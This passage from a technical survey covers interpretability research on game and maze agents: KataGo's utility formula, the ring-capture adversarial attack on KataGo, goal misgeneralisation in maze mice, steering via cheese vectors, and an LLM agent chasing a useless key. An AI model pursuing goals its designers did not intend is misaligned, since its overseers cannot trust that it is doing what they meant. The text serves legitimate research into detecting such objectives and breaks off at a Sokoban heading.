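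Two of the features they list are explicitly evaluative, and both are in the last layer. One tends to be active when the network's own value estimate is above 0.8, and the other when it is below −0.8. The estimate is in the stated range 90 per cent of the time when the first is active and 83 per cent of the time when the second is. The value head reads this layer, so it is unsurprising that some features track its output. Under the researchers' rule, each feature should be active on every square at once. A signal that is the same on every square describes the whole position and can't, by itself, rank one move above another.

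## Go networks: confident values, and preferences written into the search program

The two evaluative features in BT4 only track the network's forecast of the result. KataGo, a leading open-source engine for the board game Go, outputs a more detailed forecast of who will win, by how many points, and who will own each part of the board. A formula in its search program then sets how much a bigger win is worth. Part of KataGo's preferences are therefore written in ordinary code, which anyone can read and change.

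In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*. An *eye* is an empty space that a group completely encloses. A group with two eyes normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. At the end, players score a point for every intersection they occupy or surround (their territory), and White usually gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

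In a *ladder*, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender adds a stone to escape, and the attacker puts it in atari again. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. The group can escape if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, even on the far side of the board.

### Go terms in two policy networks

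Most of the labels for AlphaZero's chess concepts came from Stockfish's code, but many Go terms are hard to turn into code, such as *sente*, which roughly means having the initiative. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from human comments. They collected 9,524 full-size games with volunteers' comments on the moves, and chose 30 Go terms. For each term, they trained a linear probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would mention it. They also wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board: cuts, eyes, walls, and moves that start or continue a ladder.

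They probed two policy networks. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and plays like a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned from self-play much as AlphaZero did and is stronger than any human. The table gives the probes' AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing. (*Ko* is a situation in which the players could keep recapturing forever, which the rules forbid.)

| Label | Imitation network | Self-play network |
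|---|---|---|
| Patterns detected by rules (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Sente" | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In both networks, the patterns were easiest to decode from early layers and the terms from later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers hold more abstract concepts, like those in the comments.

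The probe has to predict what a commentator would write, and commentators often don't mention an atari because both players can see it. The low score for "atari" therefore doesn't mean that the networks are bad at detecting it. The probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to Go concepts. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms.

The self-play network scores slightly higher on most terms, but the two networks receive different inputs. The imitation network gets the current stones, sorted by their number of liberties, and information about ko. The self-play network gets several recent positions, which reveal the latest move. Since comments are usually about the latest move, this difference in inputs might explain part of the gap.

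The two networks' scores across the terms correlate at 0.97, although one network learned to copy moves and the other learned from a search for winning moves. A list of the concepts a probe can find is evidently a poor guide to what a network was trained to do.

It is also a poor guide to how well the network plays. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites earlier work in which a language model for Go recommended good moves but misused Go terms in its explanations.

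### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to decode, and Go networks often misplay them. The forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* quotes a description of a test in which ELF's developers followed the network's play on 100 ladder positions. The network still made mistakes late in training, even when they quadrupled the search.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) looked for the activations that Leela Zero uses to evaluate ladders. The network's input contains only the stones in the last eight positions and whose turn it is. It has 40 layers, each with 256 *channels*, which are 19×19 grids of activations. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The network typically assigned a probability of 39.7 per cent to the move that continues the ladder when there was no breaker, and 3.4 per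 cent when there was one.

Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker while copying in activations from the boards with one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9 per cent of the full change in the move's log probability. The next most influential channel produced 15.7 per cent. The edit to channel 118 replaces only 1,805 numbers. Information travels at most two intersections per layer, so these are almost the earliest layers that could hold the answer.

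Channel 118 seems to register something about stones in one diagonal direction rather than ladders themselves, and other parts of the network determine whether that matters. When Du moved one stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the channel's activations stayed nearly the same while the move probabilities changed completely. Preliminary work by others suggests that each of the other three diagonal directions has a similar channel.

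Du also located the information behind the value estimate by reading the value head's weights. The network stores evidence that the player to move is winning in one checkerboard pattern, and evidence that they are losing in another, offset by one column. Nobody has explained why it stores the information this way, and the patterns don't reveal which facts about the game go into the estimate.

### What KataGo's designers supply and train

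Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo's input already marks capturable stones. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary code computes all this before the network runs, so finding capturable stones in KataGo's activations would show as little as finding a rook in AlphaZero's.

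The outputs are readable for a different reason, which is that Wu trained them to be. Besides move probabilities and the chance of winning, KataGo predicts the final score, how uncertain that score is, and the opponent's next move. It also predicts who will own each intersection at the end, as a number from −1 to 1. During training, the program compares these predictions with what happened in the game.

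Wu added the extra predictions to speed up learning. If a network loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership errors will be concentrated in that corner, while the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Without the ownership and score predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Removing the supplied Go features and two small adjustments to passing instead made it take 1.55 times as long.

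Researchers can therefore read ownership from KataGo without training a probe. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how the ownership maps shift when extra moves are added. But a readable output need not influence play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that KataGo doesn't use the ownership output when it chooses moves. Deleting the finished map would leave the engine's moves unchanged, although training on ownership does shape the layers that all the outputs share.

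The designers' choices explain why ownership is so easy to find in KataGo, but a network can also develop something like ownership without being trained on it. In a comment on Du's post, Wu described an earlier network that had been trained only to predict human moves, never on scores or results. Its activations included a map that any Go player would recognise as predicted territory.

### The preference for points

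Most engines trained by self-play treat a win by half a point and a win by 50 points as equally good. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, so Wu made its search value points as well. If a game ends with a lead of x points, its worth to the search, called its utility, is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and x₀ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search. The arctan curve is steepest around x₀ and flattens in both directions, so the points that count most are those realistically within reach. The constant c sets how much points matter. It was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards.

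The second term lies between −c and +c. With c at 0.4, a certain win therefore scores higher than a certain loss, whatever the margins. But the search may choose a move with a slightly lower chance of winning if its expected lead is larger.

Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points and is considering three moves. The network's forecasts are as follows, where the spread is the standard deviation of the predicted lead:

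| Move | Chance of winning | Average lead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure a group | 96% | 5 | 3 |
| Invade | 92% | 20 | 14 |
| Abandon a large group | 2% | −40 | 20 |

For the secure move, the first term averages 0.96 − 0.04, or 0.92. The second term is negative because the expected lead is below 10. It averages about −0.06 over the possible scores, for a total of 0.86. The invasion gets 0.84 for winning and about 0.10 for points, for a total of 0.94, so KataGo would invade.

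If someone now sets c to zero, only the first term remains and the secure move scores higher, at 0.92 against 0.84. The choice switches when c is about 0.2. Changing c leaves the network's weights and its activations for any given position the same, so a researcher couldn't tell from them which of the two moves the engine will play.

| Rule in the search program | Secure | Invade | Abandon | Best move |
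|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only (c = 0) | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.96 | Secure |
| Winning and points (c = 0.4) | 0.86 | 0.94 | −1.25 | Invade |
| Winning and points, sign reversed | −0.86 | −0.94 | 1.25 | Abandon |

In the last row, the program multiplies every utility by −1, so it uses the same forecasts to look for ways to lose.

The policy head would hinder the reversed program, because it learned to imitate searches for winning moves. Suppose it gives the secure move a probability of 60 per cent, the invasion 38 per cent and the abandonment 0.1 per cent. The search favours moves with a high policy probability, and KataGo initially rates an untried move somewhat below the current position. With these probabilities, and if the utilities stay fixed, the reversed program wouldn't try abandoning the group until it had made about 35,000 visits. Before that, its best option would be the secure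 move, which an engine playing to win might also choose. If the policy gave the abandonment a probability of 1 per cent, the search would try it after about 500 visits.

The policy head also learned to imitate searches that gave weight to points, so setting c to zero after training would probably not remove all of the network's tendency to play for points. To measure how much remains, someone could train a second network with c at zero throughout and compare the two networks' move probabilities without search.

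### When the value estimate is confident and wrong

A strong engine's value estimate is usually a good guide to who is winning, but Wang and colleagues found positions in which KataGo's estimate fails completely. They trained a second network, the *adversary*, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

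The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture, though in some games it swings wildly first.

Training penalises such errors heavily, but it can only correct those that come up in the training games. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

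Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. KataGo's layers mostly pass information between neighbouring intersections, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can keep circulating, so that the network counts the same liberties two or three times. As evidence, Wu reported that breaking the ring makes the misjudgement disappear, even if the stones inside it remain surrounded. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was roughly right.

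In the later comment on Du's post, Wu suspected that eyes matter more than liberties. A group with many liberties can still die, but one with two eyes is almost always safe, so a network that counts one partial eye several times around the ring should judge the ring completely safe. This explanation fits KataGo better because its input marks groups with three or fewer liberties. If the network were only miscounting liberties, those marks should correct the error, yet the estimate often stays high until the last move.

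Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a board with a ring and on the same board with one stone changed to break the ring. A few channels in layer 26 differed sharply, while earlier layers did not. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. These results suggest where to look for the error, but the comparison doesn't show what those channels compute.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own, which starts a small share of its training games from ring positions. The second alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's design with a transformer. The original adversary rarely or never beats the defended networks, but new attackers beat them. In the table, the defending engine searches 65,536 positions per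 move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used rings. The transformer result counts against the neighbour-to-neighbour part of Wu's explanation, since a network without that restriction has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think training by self-play is a more likely cause, because a network that only plays itself may never have to learn about rings.

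They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the ko rule then prevents it from recapturing. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against a December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move. In one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning reaches 98 per cent by move 24, but it loses.

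The win estimates suggest that KataGo lost large groups because its search, though still aimed at winning, relied on a bad forecast. This is a simpler explanation than indifference to losing the groups, which the moves alone might suggest. The rule in the search program may also contribute. Wu has suggested that engines that also maximise points are easier to attack because they more often leave the opponent's moves unanswered.

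### Breaking the value estimate into stones

Since the value estimate can be wrong, it would help to know what produces it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to break KataGo's estimate into contributions from combinations of stones. They express the estimate as v, the log odds that White will win, and calculate v again after removing some of the stones. For two stones, the effect of the combination is

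I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

If v is 1.0 with both stones, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0 with neither, then I is 0.5, which is how much the pair contributes beyond what the two stones contribute separately. The same idea extends to larger combinations. Zhou and colleagues also add a second kind of effect, which is present if any stone in the combination is on the board.

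The number of combinations doubles with every stone, so they analysed ten stones per position and treated the rest as fixed background. That still left 1,024 versions of the board to evaluate. About 100 to 250 effects were enough to reproduce KataGo's estimates closely on all of them. The finding is that so few are enough, since a complete set of effects reproduces any function exactly.

Zhou and colleagues then asked professional Go players about the recurring combinations. Some made sense, such as a stone that added little because neighbouring stones already served the same purpose. But the professionals couldn't explain others, such as a position where the analysis credited White with 1.00 for one set of three stones and Black with 1.15 for another. KataGo's evaluations may reflect something about these shapes that people have missed. Or the odd results may come from unreliable estimates,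 because removing stones creates boards that would never arise in a real game.

The analysis describes how the output depends on the stones, but not how the network's layers compute it. It would break a mistaken estimate for a ring of stones into separate effects just as well as a correct one. It would also give the same list of effects for an engine that used the estimate to lose.

A newer method explains the choices of a whole engine without looking inside it. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, have language models write short programs that test a position for a feature, such as a lead in material. A good feature is present in positions that follow the engine's preferred move and absent after a weaker one. In chess, the best language model's features averaged about 0.30 on new positions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the method also found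 useful features in Go. Press and Golubev note that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. A feature could score perfectly even if no part of the engine computes it.

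## Maze and grid agents: goals that can be located because they move

KataGo's designers wrote its preference for points into the search program, but maze-solving agents have no search program. A network takes an image of the maze and outputs the next step, so whatever makes the agent head for one square rather than another has to come from the network. Researchers have found activations in such a network that mark one of the agent's targets, and they can often send the agent somewhere else by editing them.

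The maze game comes from Procgen, a collection of simple video games. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a randomly generated maze that contains a piece of cheese. At each step the network receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward.

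In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a mouse, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still found its way round the walls, but it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with simpler mazes and traces the idea to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

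### One reward, several goals

Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate them by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere. But agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

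More direct changes to the training levels helped more. In CoinRun, a platform game from the same collection, the researchers always put the coin at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right, often skipping the coin. When they moved the coin to a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

A third experiment removed location as a cue by training the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Go to the line" would have been a natural description of its goal during training, but it was apparently wrong.

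An agent that ends up in the wrong place may also just be lost. To tell a misdirected agent from a broken one, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a route τ. Under the first, the agent is heading for some square. Under the second, it follows a fixed rule with no goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

P(goal-directed | τ) = p_goal(τ) / (p_goal(τ) + p_rule(τ))

where p_goal(τ) averages over all the squares the agent might be heading for. In a small grid world, they calculated this for a route to the place where the target used to be. The first explanation made that route about eight million times more probable than the second. An agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else scored only 7 per cent. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

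### A value estimate that disagrees with the policy

The method that trained these agents also trains a value estimate, which guides the policy's training, but only the policy chooses the agent's moves. To see what the value estimate responds to in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared it across 950 images. It was much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

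The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate was highest when the agent stood right in front of the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Training had apparently tied the value estimate to the wall and the policy to moving right, although the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin.

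Without a search program to compare value estimates, an agent's moves may not agree with them. Treating the value estimate as the agent's objective would misidentify the objective here, even though the estimate is an explicit output.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze.

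When the cheese is not in the top-right corner, this network sometimes steers the mouse to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the two routes split at what they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the top-right corner, and from the cheese to the decision square, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

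The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it, though they are less sure of the effect of straight-line distance than of the effect of steps.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues plotted these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and saw that, in 11 of the channels, positive activations moved with the cheese.

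Replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11 per cent. That figure would have been 0 if the channels carried only the position of the cheese, so they seem to carry something else too. The contrast was weaker across whole mazes, where replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent with the cheese in a random place and 0.88 per cent with it in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent.

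In one test, Mini and colleagues changed only one activation out of 32,768. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching point on the grid of channel 55, and set the activation there to +5.5. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they took the cheese out of the maze and targeted each square in turn. The score for a square is

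P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of steps on the direct route and π₁ to πₙ are the probabilities that the edited network gives to those steps. Taking the nth root allows a fair comparison between long and short routes. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

The score is a typical probability for one step, so it is much higher than the chance of completing a route. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a 10-step route without a detour 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695. Editing the other ten channels therefore helps more than the averages suggest, but control is still far from complete. Control was weakest for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

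Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. If the 11 channels were the network's only way of registering cheese, the edits should have worked about as well as the cheese did. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they didn't find.

### The place and the pull towards it

The channels mark a place, though Mini and colleagues describe them as a representation of the network's goal. A mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know where the cheese was, and its channels might look the same. The evidence that this mouse seeks the marked place is that it moves towards the new mark after an edit. That tendency must come from how the later layers use the channels, which nobody has traced.

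Another of their experiments supports this reading. They ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which they call the cheese vector:

cheese vector = activations(maze with cheese) − activations(same maze, no cheese)

Subtracting this vector while the mouse was navigating made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding the vector had no effect, though it should have strengthened the pursuit if the vector measured how strongly the network pursues cheese. The vector also worked in a different maze, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location, not how strongly the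 network pursues it.

The researchers built a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing each maze with a copy in which an open path led further toward that corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse all the way into the corner, when it normally stops short. To their surprise, subtracting the vector didn't make the mouse less likely to head that way. They suspect that the network tracks a priority for the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority, but subtracting the vector should then lower it. The vector may encode only that a path to the far corner exists, since that is how the two mazes differed.

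Mini and colleagues identified circuits for only one of the network's two apparent goals, the one that moves from maze to maze.

### Probes for the cheese, a gem and the corner

The researchers who in 2023 defined an internal objective as the criterion by which an agent selects its actions tried to detect one with probes in the same family of maze networks. They reasoned that a criterion for reaching the cheese must include the cheese's position, so a probe should be able to find that position in the layers that choose the action. They had no way to locate those layers, so they assumed the layers were in the middle or towards the end of the network.

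The experiment compared a network that seeks cheese with one that goes to the top-right corner and one with random weights. The main probe uses the activations at a single grid position to predict whether the cheese is there, and guessing would score 0.5. In the middle and later layers, the cheese's position was easier to decode from the cheese-seeking network than from the other two. The probe still scored above 0.5 on the random network, because that network's layers preserve the layout of the image and its shortcut connections carry earlier activations forward.

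A second experiment included a red gem that the cheese-seeking network had no reason to approach. Probes could locate the cheese and the mouse in the later layers, but they did about as poorly on the gem as they did on the random network. The difficulty of finding the gem in the raw image does not seem to explain the low score. The gem was harder to find there than the cheese, but the mouse was harder still, and probes located it well in the later layers.

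The researchers originally described a probe's score as a stand-in for *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong, and they added a correction. For any position X and any layer f,

I(X; f(image)) ≤ I(X; image)

because no layer can hold more information about the maze than the image does. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 128 squares. The image shows exactly where it is, which is worth log₂ 128, or 7 bits. No layer can carry more than 7 bits about it, and a layer in which the probe fails completely might still carry all 7 in a scrambled form.

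The low score for the gem therefore doesn't prove that the network discarded the gem's position. The network kept the cheese's position easy to read but not the gem's.

The researchers used these results to build a simple detector. They ran a network for one step in each of 1,500 mazes, trained probes for the cheese and the gem, and predicted that the network was pursuing whichever object's probe scored higher. This gave the right answer for the cheese-seeking network, and it worked to some extent when they swapped the gem for a yellow star. The detector only chooses between candidates somebody has already listed. It also can't distinguish a network that goes to the cheese from one that avoids it, since both would represent its location.

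The detector failed completely for the network that goes to the top-right corner. The researchers probed for the corner's position, but the probe found it in all their networks, so the score couldn't distinguish the one that goes there. They wrote that it wasn't clear how the corner-seeking network represents "top right", if it does at all.

Anyone watching can see which corner the network goes to, but researchers with access to every activation could not find what in the network represents that destination. There may be no such representation, because a network whose weights favour "up" and "right" wherever the maze allows would often end up in the same corner without representing it as a destination.

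### Subtracting one network from another

If a network stores a constant goal in its weights, retraining it on a different goal should change those weights. One researcher tried to use this to isolate the objective of a small reinforcement-learning agent. The researcher trained a network on a reward A until it had learned its environment well, which gave weights W_A, then trained it further in the same environment on a very different reward B, which gave weights W_B. If the network had already learned the environment, the change Δ = W_B − W_A should mostly reflect the new objective.

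To check, the researcher subtracted the change from the first network:

W* = W_A − Δ = 2W_A − W_B

If Δ meant "pursue B", subtracting it should make the network avoid B. The subtraction would probably also damage the network's skills, so the researcher briefly retrained it on A to repair them. The repaired network showed no visible tendency to avoid B.

The researcher blamed the method's assumptions that a network works out its moves afresh from its knowledge and a separate objective, and that a new reward therefore changes little except the objective. A network that has learned habits for particular situations would have to change the habits themselves. Δ mixes those changes with any improvements in how the network models the environment.

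The method also assumes that reversing a change in the weights reverses the change in behaviour. This can fail even in a toy network whose attraction to B is the product of two weights. Both weights are 0.1 after training on A, so the attraction is 0.01. Training on B raises both to 1, and the attraction becomes 1. The subtraction sets each weight to 2 × 0.1 − 1, or −0.8, which makes the attraction 0.64. The network that should have been repelled by B is strongly attracted to it. Real networks have many layers of weights, so there is no reason to expect them to behave more simply.

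The researcher proposed training several copies of the first network on different rewards and averaging the changes, hoping the unrelated parts would cancel out, but reported no results. Rajcic and Søgaard used probes to try to read a network's task from its raw weights, but did no better.

### Orderly preferences, predicted from outside

An agent can have consistent preferences even if nobody can find them in its weights. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

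Nothing in the training required these choices to make sense together, since most of the pairs were new to the agent. To test whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and predicted

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Under this formula, if A scores 1 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, the agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. The formula cannot fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In 89.7 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

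The preferences also depended on the whole history of training. Agents that had learned a second goal kept some attraction to the first. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and the second goal's new feature less. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent trained on yellow lines had chosen by colour. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model that simulates how training would change only a few variables.

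The method doesn't examine the networks' internals. The scores summarise an agent's choices much as a chess rating summarises a player's results, and no one has shown that the networks contain such scores or compare them. Still, knowing how an agent was trained currently seems more useful than a probe for predicting which object it will choose.

### A language model that reads the maze as text

Designers can tell a language model its goal in words, which removes the doubt about what they meant. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written as text, with one token for each square, and asked it to reach a goal square, moving one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from completely open to mazes with a single route. The model could see the whole grid and wrote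 out some reasoning before each move.

The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before this reasoning, and again after it. Each probe takes the activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Running the probe on every square produces a map. A nonlinear probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear one stayed below 40 per cent.

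These maps showed the goal's position only roughly. On 15×15 grids, the probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 87 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the squares it gave that label were correct. It therefore marked about a dozen squares as the goal on a typical grid. These squares clustered around the true goal, and the most likely one was less than two steps from it on average.

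Reasoning lowered the probe's overall accuracy in mapping the grid from 75 to 60 per cent, and the share of its "goal" labels that were correct from about 15 to 4 per cent, according to the study's conference poster. Accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. The researchers think the model shifts from representing the grid to representing the step it is about to take. It has also written down its reasoning by then, so it may not need to keep the map in those activations.

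It isn't clear that the model uses the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the map, and more than half of its mistakes on the real grid would have been good moves if the map were accurate. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But more of the moves were optimal on the real grid than on the map. The maps matched the moves better when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but adding any candidates would improve the match to some extent.

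Interventions didn't settle the question. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a second version of the prompt and copied the resulting activations into the original run. Patching a single layer at the kind of tokens the probes had read didn't change the model's choice. The choice changed only when they patched every layer at once at the grid tokens or the tokens just before the answer.

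The model's behaviour also suggested an aim that was not in the prompt. When the researchers added a key and a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. They found this tendency from the model's moves, and the probes had no label for it.

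### Sub-goals, and a target that the agent doesn't seek

Sub-goals change during a task, which gives a probe variation to learn from even if nobody states them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer network on the behaviour of agents visiting places in a grid world. The data didn't include the agents' current sub-goal, but a linear probe's accuracy at identifying it jumped from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network.

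The clearest case of a decoded sub-goal that also controls what happens next comes from a coding model studied by Sen Sharma and colleagues. They could get a correct description of the model's next sub-task from the end of the previous line of code about 60 per cent of the time. When they let the relevant attention heads read the task list from a different prompt, the model switched to the next sub-task on that list about 94 per cent of the time, which supports their view that it keeps re-reading the prompt. The experiments identify which item on the list comes next, but they don't locate whatever makes the model work through the list.

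A target can also be easy to decode when the agent is heading somewhere else. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In each simulated scene, they changed only the instruction, so that it named a different object that the robot could see and reach. Depending on the policy, the robot still went for the originally named object between 86.5 and 98.3 per cent of the time, and for the newly named one at most 13 per cent.

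Language did affect the policies' behaviour. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut one policy's success rate on these tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. In the two policies Jiang and colleagues probed, a linear probe could identify the newly named object almost perfectly.

That accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because the probe read activations at the words of the instruction, which included the object's name. It still rules out the explanation that the policies had lost the name. Attention maps suggest where the failure happens. In one example, the target in the instruction was barbecue sauce, but attention from its name stayed on the tomato sauce that the policy had learned to pick up in that scene.

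Jiang and colleagues point out that many robot datasets repeatedly pair a scene with a single target, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene. The mouse's training had the same flaw, since the cheese was always in the corner. When the robot's instruction named a different object, the policy's activations still encoded which object to fetch, but the policy usually fetched the one paired with that scene in training.

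## Sokoban planners: readable plans, and the search for what ranks them

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is more consistent than the robot policies. Researchers can decode most of its planned route for each box, and it usually follows that route.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so some moves are impossible to undo. Suppose a box is on b4 and a target is on d2, with walls on b2 and c3, where letters run across the grid and numbers run up it. Pushing the box down to b3 puts it in a corner, with one wall below it and another to its right. To push it up or left, the player would have to stand inside a wall, so the box is stuck and the level is lost. The player has to push the box right to d4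 first, then down to d2.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the kind of network whose internals later studies examined. "Model-free" means the agent has no built-in program for predicting what a move will do. The agent also has no tree search, and it learns from reward by trial and error. One version still solved 94 per cent of medium-difficulty levels and 80 per cent of the hardest set.

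The most studied version has three layers. Each layer has 32 channels the size of the board and updates them by applying the same small grids of weights, called *kernels*, at every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. It also carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation. As in the maze agents, the policy picks the move and the value estimate is used only in training.

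The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and earns 10 for filling all four. Each step carries a small penalty to encourage short solutions.

### A plan laid out on the board

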